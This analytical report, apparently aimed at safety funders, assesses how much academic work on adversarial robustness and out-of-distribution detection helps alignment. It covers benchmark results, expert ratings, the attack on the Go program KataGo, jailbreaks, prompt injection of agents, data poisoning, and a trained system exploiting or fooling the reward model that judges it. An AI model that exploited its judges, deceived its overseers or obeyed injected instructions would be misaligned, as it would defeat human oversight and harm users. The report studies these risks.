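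| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 113 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 2 |

Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up a quarter of these papers. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk add up to 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva excluded workshops, preprints and company reports, so the count leaves out any work on these topics that appeared there. It still measures how rarely the main conferences had published such work, which is what matters for estimating how much of it mainstream research supplies.

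The table leaves out robustness research on image classifiers because Silva put it in a separate reliability class, along with research on models' uncertainty. Much of the academic work on the two main cases therefore doesn't count as safety here. To see how much the definition matters, Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, whose broad definition of safety includes robustness. Of 1,882 papers they called safety, only 27.3% fell into Silva's narrow safety class. Another 31.0% went to reliability, 32.1% to general machine learning and the rest to ethics.

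The 27.3% figure counts papers by subject and doesn't measure how useful they are, so it isn't a good estimate of c. It counts a weak red-teaming paper in full and leaves out a deep result about image classifiers, even one that applies to every neural network. The figure also comes from a first screening designed to keep doubtful papers. A second, stricter reading removed about three in ten of all the papers that the screening had labelled as safety. The comparison does show that a "safety" label under the broad definition is weak evidence that a paper concerns severe risks.

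Other counts also differ because they include different kinds of work as safety research. *Brainrot* (2026) reports more than 2,000 safety papers at the leading conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total, up from about 600 in 2022. Silva found only 160 in 2023, at a heavily overlapping set of conferences. A significant portion of the papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) deal with safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while avoiding damage. Silva classed some work of this sort as general machine learning because it uses safety terms in a different sense.

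Mainstream research has also absorbed safety work beyond the two main cases. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 conference papers and shows that work on preference alignment, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, passed 200 papers a year by 2025.

Companies supply a good part of this work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from a group of academic institutions and 255 from a group of companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The ratio depends on which institutions the study followed, but the companies produced more than half as many papers as the academic institutions, while Leech had put all commercial AI research at about a tenth of academic research. A funder who counts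 only university papers will therefore underestimate the amount of mainstream safety research.

### Why academic papers may miss the safety version

The forum essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that AI safety should become a respected academic field because publishing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and universities provide mentors. A critic replied that academics have to publish, so they study what they can do with current systems and pick subproblems they can solve quickly. He thought that academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but that the world needs a solution in ten.

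Benchmarks add to this pressure. A student can show an improvement on a benchmark within months, but only because its designers chose a version of the problem that a computer can score. Almost 94% of the safety papers in Silva's study relied on automated metrics, and fewer than 1% drew on systems in use. In a 2022 forum post that rates areas of safety research, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside mention a similar criticism of adversarial robustness, that most papers use particular kinds of changes to images and the field largely ignores unforeseen attacks and large distortions. A real attacker isn't bound by those limits, and neither is an AI system that exploits the errors of a learned judge.

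The academia essay accepted that researchers would chase imperfect measures to some extent, but argued that this was better than the existing situation, in which safety researchers could hardly measure progress. The history of OOD detection gives this view some support, since an easy test and a simple baseline helped start the modern field.

Universities also lack computing power, which Hendrycks and Woodside say is why academics rarely study adversarial robustness in larger systems. A safety funder could increase the share of academic work that counts towards the safety problem by paying for computing time for existing labs to test their methods on large models.

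Hendrycks and Woodside defend robustness research on images. They argue that an attacker can use gradients to search for the worst change to an image, while attacks on text were weaker in 2022 and often didn't use gradients, so images gave a more direct view of how to withstand a powerful optimiser. If this is right, image research is more relevant to alignment than it looks. They also report the objection that little knowledge seemed to pass between image and text research. To a safety funder, much of the value of past robustness work depends on how far its lessons carry over.

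Interpretability shows how much the popular version of a topic can differ from the safety version. In the debate on academia, one participant said that progress on mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a network, had come disproportionately from outside universities. The reply was that academics had produced the most important advances in interpretability generally, such as SHAP and LIME, two tools for explaining a model's predictions. Both can be right, because they mean different kinds of research. The radiology commenter on Leech's essay believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI models had very little value for understanding how they work inside. If so, c would be below 10% in a field with a great many papers.

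The most practical reply in the academia debate came from a commenter called Steven, who objected to judging universities as a whole. Some projects on his own list of useful safety work clearly suited academia, and others were a terrible fit. Someone who is already a professor can also work well there, while someone without the right credentials can't. The essay's author agreed that one should decide case by case.

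Steven also suspected that if a donor endows a professorship in AI safety, the university will take the money, let its professors do what they would have done anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. He contrasted this with paying for a particular project led by a particular professor, which the donor can judge on its merits. So the average relevance of a field may be a few percent while a well-chosen grant in that field is almost entirely relevant. The low average is then a reason to stop giving general support, but it is little help in judging an individual grant.

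### Progress that comes with better models

A benchmark can also mislead if scores on it rise whenever models improve in general. Silva kept reliability papers out of the safety class partly for this reason, and cites *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues on whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. Researchers can test a benchmark by scoring many models on both it and general tests of ability, then checking how closely the two sets of scores correlate. If the correlation is strong, developers will probably raise the safety score just by building more capable models, and extra safety funding adds little.

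Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, shows how this can happen. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, while a better model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The weaker model scores

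0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and the better one scores

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

A lower Brier score is better, so the score improves even though calibration has not changed. Hendrycks and Woodside advise safety researchers not to use it as their main summary, because it correlates with general ability much more closely than measures of calibration error do.

They applied the same standard to the two main cases, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection. In their view, general progress barely helps robustness and helps anomaly detection somewhat, but even a model with nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs would not come close to solving anomaly detection, and some common training methods make it worse. These judgements date from 2022, and models have changed a great deal since then. If they still hold, a funder can't assume that better models will make up for the work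 academics leave undone.

This kind of test has limits. A weak correlation means better models alone won't fix a problem, but the problem might still be unimportant. A strong correlation among existing models may also disappear when developers train new models differently.

### Two sets of expert ratings

In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas for how much they help with "existential safety", or preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. Hendrycks and Woodside gave each area they assessed one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The table compares some of the scores, with Critch's "helpfulness" and Hendrycks and Woodside's "importance" in the same column.

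| Raters | Topic | Value for safety | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | OOD robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 (2015), 3/10 (2020), 1/10 (2030) |
| Critch | Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 (2015), 1/10 (2020), 0/10 (2030) |
| Critch | Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 (2015), 6/10 (2020), 2/10 (2030) |
| Critch | Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 (2015), 8/10 (2020), 7/10 (2030) |
| Hendrycks and Woodside | Adversarial robustness | 3/3 | 1/3 |
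| Hendrycks and Woodside | Anomaly detection | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Hendrycks and Woodside | Transparency | 3/3 | 1/3 |

The raters agree that robustness research no longer lacks attention. Critch thinks it never did, because companies can't sell AI products that fail in new surroundings. Hendrycks and Woodside note that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations at the time, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.

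They disagree far more about value. A funder who accepts Critch's 1/10 for OOD robustness would have a reason to leave the field even if nobody else worked in it. Hendrycks and Woodside's three points are a reason to stay in some part of the field. They think that in adversarial robustness, few people study large systems, attacks whose type isn't specified in advance, or attackers with large budgets. In anomaly detection, they think the neglected areas are text data and inputs designed to evade detection.

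Critch's neglect scores measure something different from Hendrycks and Woodside's, as their ratings of two similar topics show. Critch gave interpretability 6/10 for neglect in 2020. Two years later, Hendrycks and Woodside gave transparency their lowest neglect score because it had a large community and plenty of funding, though they also said that the area had struggled to find a solid line of attack. Critch defines neglect as the gap between current technical progress and what he thinks the world needs, and says he isn't measuring "buzz", so a field with thousands of unproductive researchers still counts as neglected by his definition.

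Putting any of these scores into the formula for marginal value would therefore be a mistake. A neglect score of 1/10 doesn't mean a field has ten times the resources of one that scores 10/10. Hendrycks and Woodside's importance ratings hardly separate the topics either, since honest AI, hidden "Trojan" behaviour and the avoidance of power-seeking also get three points. Critch calls his scores entirely subjective and says he formed them with essentially no deference to other researchers. Hendrycks helped build both of the fields he rated, so he has some stake in their importance. The raters' reasons for their scores are more useful to a funder than the numbers.

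Some of the reasons have also weakened. Silva found that papers on attacking, defending and constraining models, and on the threats they pose, rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as the field turned to language models. The gap Hendrycks and Woodside saw in research on text is probably smaller now, at least for attacks on chatbots.

### Does better robustness mainly bring deployment forward?

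Critch gives OOD robustness a low score because he expects companies to use progress in this area mostly to deploy more AI systems more quickly. He also thinks researchers in the area rarely reflect on society and human values, and so fail to see the consequences of the technology they help to build. His helpfulness scores take harmful uses of the research into account, so a field can score low even if it solves its own problem well.

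The deployment argument depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose a company releases its system as soon as reliability reaches 90 points. Reliability is now 80 and rises by 5 points a year, so the release is two years away. If outside research adds 5 points today, the company releases the system a year earlier, with the same reliability of 90 points.

In the discussion of Critch's post, a critic proposed a different rule, under which companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed. For example, a company might release its system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 150. The scores start at 80 and 50, and each rises by 5 points a year. Without outside research, the company releases the system after two years, with reliability at 90. If outside research adds 5 points of reliability at the start, the total starts at 135 and the company releases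 the system after a year and a half, with reliability at 92.5. The research still brings the release forward, but the released system is also more reliable.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. He gave no data for this. The claim seems most plausible for products such as self-driving cars, where a single failure can kill someone, and less plausible for a chatbot that people find useful despite its mistakes. Critch's rule also assumes that the company can tell how reliable its system is. If a system passes every test before release and then behaves differently in use, better methods for handling distribution shift would not change the release date but could prevent real harm.

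Another objection starts from Critch's own view that computer scientists help most when they show that companies could meet some future public demand, such as one for fair AI systems, because lawmakers rarely require what looks impossible. A critic pointed out that many such demands will take the form "make sure the system has this property". Researchers first need a way to train the system to have the property, and then need robustness research to make sure it keeps the property in new situations. On this view, OOD robustness is part of meeting almost any such demand, so a score of 1/10 looks too low.

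Critch claimed that someone who wants to reduce extinction risk can find better work to do than this research, which is close to the funder's question. He didn't want people to avoid the subject, though. He gave it 4/10 for educational value and said he wasn't advocating fear of the research on the grounds that it "shortens timelines".

The deployment argument applies only partly to adversarial robustness. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, nearly all the methods for defending image models against attacks did not improve the models' general abilities, and adversarial training sharply reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. A company in a hurry has little reason to adopt a defence that makes its product worse, unless attacks are keeping the product off the market. This research is therefore less likely to speed up deployment than work on ordinary distribution shift, and companies are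 less likely to pay for it.

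## What academic research on adversarial robustness covered and left out

Academic research on adversarial robustness has mostly dealt with the narrow problem of stopping an image classifier from changing its answer when someone alters the pixels very slightly. Its contribution to alignment depends on how well the results apply to larger changes, attackers with fewer constraints, and systems that do more than label images.

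### The standard problem

Researchers usually work with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so to a network it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is a list of 3,072 changes, and the rules limit its size with an Lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

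With p = 2, this is ordinary distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the L∞ norm is the largest change alone. A perturbation that changes one value by 3 and another by 4 has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4. The most common rule for CIFAR-10 allows an L∞ norm of up to 8/255. Image files store colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8. A value of 100, for example, may become anything from 92 to 108.

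Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the network still labels correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because stronger attacks may exist.

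The standard defence is adversarial training, whose objective is

min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

J is again the loss on the network's answer, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part searches for the allowed perturbation that makes the answer worst, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss in those worst cases.

The attack by Goodfellow and his co-authors took a single step, and the usual training method now takes ten smaller ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with a random perturbation. Each of the ten steps moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any value that has moved by more than 8/255 back to that limit. With this search, each training step takes about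 nine times as much computation as normal.

Most researchers then test the finished network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Researchers who choose their own attack can easily choose a weak one. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of that name, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original evaluations checked in a large study.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

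RobustBench ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for them. The table gives each year's best entry in the CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026.

| Year of publication | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
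| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 15 points in the first year and by 14 points over the next five. The 2023 network trained on an extra 50 million artificial images, and the 2024 network on 300 million. The top-ranked network still fails on more than a quarter of the test images. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the highest robust accuracy in RobustBench is 42.66%.

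The ranking also includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than no defence at all. Two of them appeared at leading conferences. A 2024 defence scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the current leader, but a test adapted to that defence lowered the figure to 73.10%.

The ranking includes no network published after 2024. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended networks in this category, all from 2018 to 2024. Progress may have stopped, but researchers may also have stopped submitting their networks or moved on to language models.

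Bunzel asked how much accuracy on unaltered images networks lose when these defences are added. Papers usually report this accuracy for a defended network but not for a comparable undefended one. On CIFAR-10, he found that defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks trail the best undefended one by 13 points. He argues that a company might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection, but that a loss of ten could make the product unusable.

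### Would larger models solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, asked whether the field had simply used too little computing power. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the remaining error with a formula of the kind that developers use for language models:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

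N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E stays the same however large the network becomes. In the formula, B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images, since better images helped the networks learn more from each example.

Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimated that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many, which they equated with running 25,000 of the leading chips of the time for 3,000 years. Even then, robustness levels off at about 90%.

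They then showed people some of the attacked images and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted, as with a horse that no longer looked like one. A network could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark only by giving labels that people would reject.

These 2024 estimates extend a curve far beyond the data behind it. The human study was small, and a better training method would change the curve. The prediction has held up so far in one limited respect, since their network still ranked first two years later.

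Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation of why adversarial robustness is so hard to achieve. They made many images by altering random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, then measured how many independent directions the images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20.

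A set that spreads in almost every direction comes close to every possible image, so an attacker needs only a small change to move a picture of a dog into the network's set of "cats". In a simplified model of the geometry, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set goes from a few dimensions to all of them. The theory predicts that networks with lower-dimensional sets are more robust, and the 18 networks tested followed this pattern. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension of these sets remained very far from the figure for photographs.

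Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found that it accepted as vast a range of images for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. They therefore treat adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, because getting a system to behave well on every possible input may be harder than getting it to recognise a cat.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks. People would also call a drawing or a noisy photograph a cat, but the dataset doesn't include those. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about real photographs, so images that score above 90% may not represent what they normally classify as a cat. Still, this academic research on small perturbations is relevant to alignment because it examines how far a network's concepts differ from ours.

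### Do real attackers follow these rules?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised the standard problem from a computer security perspective. Their co-authors included Goodfellow, who had helped to start this line of research. The group found that well over fifty papers used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small Lp norm. In many of these papers, the researchers said they were making systems more secure.

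Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- a copy that nobody can tell from the original
- a visibly altered copy that keeps the content
- anything that doesn't look suspicious
- anything that delivers a certain payload, such as an advertisement or working malware
- anything at all

They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey the first of these limits but found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers are on his side and don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

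The Lp norm is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to notice, but for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm. Two changes with the same norm can look completely different.

Gilmer and colleagues aimed this criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and they accepted that there are scientific reasons to study small perturbations. Their list also helps in judging how relevant the research is to alignment. A system in training that exploits a learned judge's errors can produce any output, not just slight adjustments to an approved answer. It therefore belongs at the unlimited end of the list, while most of the academic work is at the other end.

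The standard problem is defensible as a first step, because a system that fails under tiny changes will also fail under unlimited ones. Robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to unlimited changes, but not sufficient. Researchers can test whether progress on the smaller problem also brings progress on the larger one.

### Unforeseen attacks and larger changes

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack on a hundred classes from ImageNet, then measured how well each network withstood attacks it had not been trained on. Six of the attacks served as the unforeseen ones, including warping the image, covering it with artificial fog or snow, and altering its compressed form.

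Their score adds up a network's accuracy at six strengths of an attack and divides by the accuracy of networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as the networks trained against the attack. The table shows a selection, with the size of the training attack in the first column.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
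|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some of the protection from L∞ training carries over to unforeseen attacks, and moderate training tripled the score against them. But raising the perturbation size from 4 to 16 gained 17 points against L∞ attacks and lost almost 5 against unforeseen ones. Past that point, a paper that reports progress on the standard measure may describe a network that is worse against unforeseen attacks. For a funder, this means the next piece of academic work could even make a negative contribution.

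The experiment dates from 2019, and six attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try. Two of its authors, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, later helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which called for more work on visible and unforeseen attacks. This matters for the funding question because people with safety motives were supplying some of the work that the mainstream had left out.

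Academics have also tried larger perturbations, though results on these do not count toward the main rankings. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for a small network on CIFAR-10 with the usual ten-step training. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at the standard size of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Giving every image the same label would score 10% at any size. Some of this decline may be unavoidable, because large perturbations can change what a picture shows. RobustBench lists a 2022 paper on training against large perturbations, but ranks it 39th based on its result at 8/255.

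### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether these weaknesses disappear as systems become more capable. The best Go programs play far better than any person, and they are designed to withstand an opponent because they face one in every game.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, summarises an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

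KataGo looks ahead before it moves, which should protect it from errors in its network's evaluations. More search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps, far more than it needs for superhuman play. The attack also worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. DeepMind researchers independently beat their own copy of AlphaZero at about the same time.

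In this experiment, the attacker plays legal moves against KataGo. The input is always an ordinary board position, so Lp norms have no role. A benchmark of slightly altered photographs could not have revealed the weakness, although the academic field had prepared people to look for it. The result suggests that a system can be excellent on average and still lose reliably to an opponent that has practised against it. FAR.AI admits that Go may not represent other settings and that KataGo was known to have trouble with positions that require careful counting. A system without such gaps might be much harder to exploit.

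This work came from a safety group, but DeepMind's result means the world would probably have learned of the weakness anyway. Funding the FAR.AI experiment therefore made less difference than the experiment's importance suggests. The funding's contribution was the extra detail and what the group went on to do with it.

### When one network judges another

In training from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This setup was the first link between adversarial examples and alignment, and it differs from the academic problem in how errors are discovered.

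Suppose a reward model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 a higher score than any good answer. A test on 100 random answers has about a 1% chance of including such a case. If the developer instead generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, because any such answer would outscore all the good ones. The larger search raises the risk even though the reward model's error rate stays the same.

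FAR.AI's essay describes many alignment proposals as having a main system that acts in the world and helper systems that train or check it. It rates the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and for methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, because in both the main system gains by fooling the helper. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation of human behaviour, where the main system has little to gain, and for tools that only inspect a finished system. The group based these ratings on its own judgement, not on measurements.

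However, reward models may only need to be accurate on the answers that the language model currently gives, and developers can collect fresh human ratings as those answers change. Developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's errors. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training slower and more expensive, because people have to correct more mistakes, but it doesn't make the result dangerous.

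FAR.AI agrees that fresh ratings help, but worries that the main system could find new errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well. The disagreement is partly about how many corrections people would have to make. If each correction fixes a whole class of errors, a modest number of ratings may be enough. If people have to correct almost every error separately, they might as well rate the answers directly and do without the reward model. Ratings are also a better safeguard on tasks where people can still tell a good answer from a bad one than on tasks where the system is supposed to outperform them.

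Research on image classifiers answers few of these questions. The right label for a slightly altered picture of a cat is known, because it still shows a cat, but somebody has to decide what score a language model's new answer deserves. The idea of training against worst cases still applies, as does the lesson that accuracy on random test data is a poor guide to behaviour under a determined search for failures. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that someone would do so afterwards and 35% that nobody ever would. It therefore put more hope in alignment methods that can tolerate errors in the helpers.

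### Language models

Academic attention has moved to language models, which should make the work more relevant to alignment. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the shift has also made the work much harder to do well. The group, which includes Carlini, comes from the AI company Anthropic and the university ETH Zurich. They published the paper at ICML in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

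The image problem had clear rules, since a label is either right or wrong and a perturbation is either within the limit or outside it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce harmful content despite its training, so researchers first have to decide what counts as harmful. Many use another language model as the judge, but that model makes mistakes and may also be open to attack. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly just because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

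Researchers also have not agreed on what an attacker may do. Any text could be an attack, and some studies let the attacker retrain the model. Allowing this for an image classifier would be pointless, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate. Automated searches work less well on text than on images, and Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore train mostly against attacks they already know. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two groups may test different systems under the same name.

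In their survey, the closest case to goal misgeneralisation is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The agent might open a web page and then send an email its user never asked for. It still acts competently, but on the wrong task, so counting wrong labels would not reveal the failure. Proper tests need realistic settings with working tools. These are expensive to build, so many studies simulate them and use a language model to judge the outcome.

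Prompt injection still differs from the failure that worries alignment researchers most, because an outsider supplies the bad goal. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data so that a model behaves badly only in certain circumstances. This is closer to that failure in one respect, because the unwanted behaviour ends up inside the model. A rigorous experiment on poisoning would require training large models from scratch with and without the tampering, which can cost millions of dollars, so academics are unlikely to run one.

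Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that progress has slowed because the field has finally taken on the real problem and is doing more relevant work. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but think that worst-case security has barely improved. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument. They allow for some progress and mainly argue that nobody can measure it well.

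The position paper gives funders a reason not to assume that research is useful because it studies the right systems. Research on language models may still teach little if nobody can tell whether a defence works. The paper suggests that scientific papers return to small, precisely defined problems, like those the Lp norm once provided. Researchers could then measure progress again, but a whole field could also spend another ten years on the wrong simplification.

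### What safety research took from the academic field

Academic robustness research seems to have contributed more through its methods than through the problems it solved in a decade of work. Gilmer and colleagues noted that three papers, all by Carlini and his co-authors, had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. Such episodes led to the rule that researchers must test a defence with attacks designed specifically against it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with Carlini as first author, gives advice on how to do this. It treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance, since classifiers that outperform people on normal inputs can do worse than any person under attack.

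These habits now help with newer problems. Some researchers hope to prevent harmful behaviour by watching for warning signs in a language model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for adversarial images once seemed to work but later failed, and that early tests of the new methods have also found weaknesses. Knowing this history can keep a safety team from relying on a detector just because its first results were good.

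The field also trained people, a benefit that a funder would miss by judging it only on CIFAR-10 scores. Rando and Carlini both list Anthropic as their employer on the position paper, and Steinhardt and Hendrycks worked on unforeseen attacks before they set out a wider safety agenda. It is hard to say how much credit academic robustness research deserves for this, since these researchers might have learned the same skills elsewhere.

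Most of this benefit is already available to everyone. RobustBench has a public library of more than 80 robust networks, and the advice on testing is free to read. Another grant for a defence on CIFAR-10 would not produce the same lessons again. It might train another good researcher, but mainstream funders also pay for that.

### What the case implies for the relevant share

The evidence points to different values of c for different parts of the field. Suppose that 70% of academic robustness money goes to small changes in images, and that 1% of this work also helps with the alignment-specific variant. The other 30% goes to language models, and a share r of that work helps. Then

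c = 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × r.

These numbers are invented, but they show that c depends mainly on r. In the earlier example with equal weights, if r is 5%, c is 2.2% and a little more safety money should go to robustness. If r is 15%, c is 5.2% and about half of the safety money should leave. If r is 30%, c is 9.7% and all of it should leave. Doubling the relevance of the image research adds only 0.7 points to c, so the long argument about Lp norms affects the decision much less than the newer work on language models does.

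A funder's estimate of r depends heavily on which dangers it wants to prevent. A funder worried about people misusing capable models will count most jailbreak research, which gives a high r and a reason to leave that work to others. A funder worried mainly about systems that exploit their own judges will count far less of it. If a funder changes its definition of the problem, it also has to change the importance it assigns to the problem.

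Little of the image research transfers directly to reward models and other judges, and jailbreak studies deal with judges mainly when one interferes with measuring something else. c is probably low for this narrower topic, so a funder could stop paying for new image defences and still have good reason to spend more on the robustness of judges. The same goes for costly poisoning experiments, provided the companies that own large models aren't already doing them.

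## What academic research on out-of-distribution detection covered and left out

Most academic research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has focused on detecting when a photograph shows something outside the classes a classifier has learned. These detectors would help with alignment if an AI system about to pursue the wrong goal also showed signs of being in an unfamiliar situation. In the few experiments that tested this, using the more elaborate detectors to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random.

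### How a standard detector works

A detector turns each input into a number and compares it with a cut-off. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the number as a score S(x) and the cut-off as a threshold λ. The detector flags the input x as out-of-distribution when

S(x) ≥ λ.

The best-known score uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier uses the softmax function to give each class it knows a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The largest one is called the maximum softmax probability. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.97, the maximum is 0.97. If it gives "cat" 0.40, "dog" 0.35 and "truck" 0.25, the maximum is only 0.40, and the picture may show something else. The detector uses the negative of this maximum as S(x), so inputs with lower confidence score as stranger.

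Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 on three familiar pictures, and 0.95, 0.60 and 0.50 on three unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags everything below 0.80 catches two of the unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags one familiar one. Raising the cut-off to 0.97 catches all three unfamiliar pictures but also flags two familiar ones.

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. The six pictures above make nine pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar picture, and the unfamiliar picture has the lower confidence in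 seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. Out of a million inputs, it raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so a person who has to check every alarm will find that only about one in 54 is correct.

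### From one baseline to a crowded benchmark

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score on images, text and speech. Confidence was misleading by itself but useful for comparing inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits was on average 92% confident on printed characters, but it was usually even more confident on digits, so the AUROC was 85%. The score worked less well when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a program that had learned grammar from newspaper text, it barely distinguished weblogs from newspapers.

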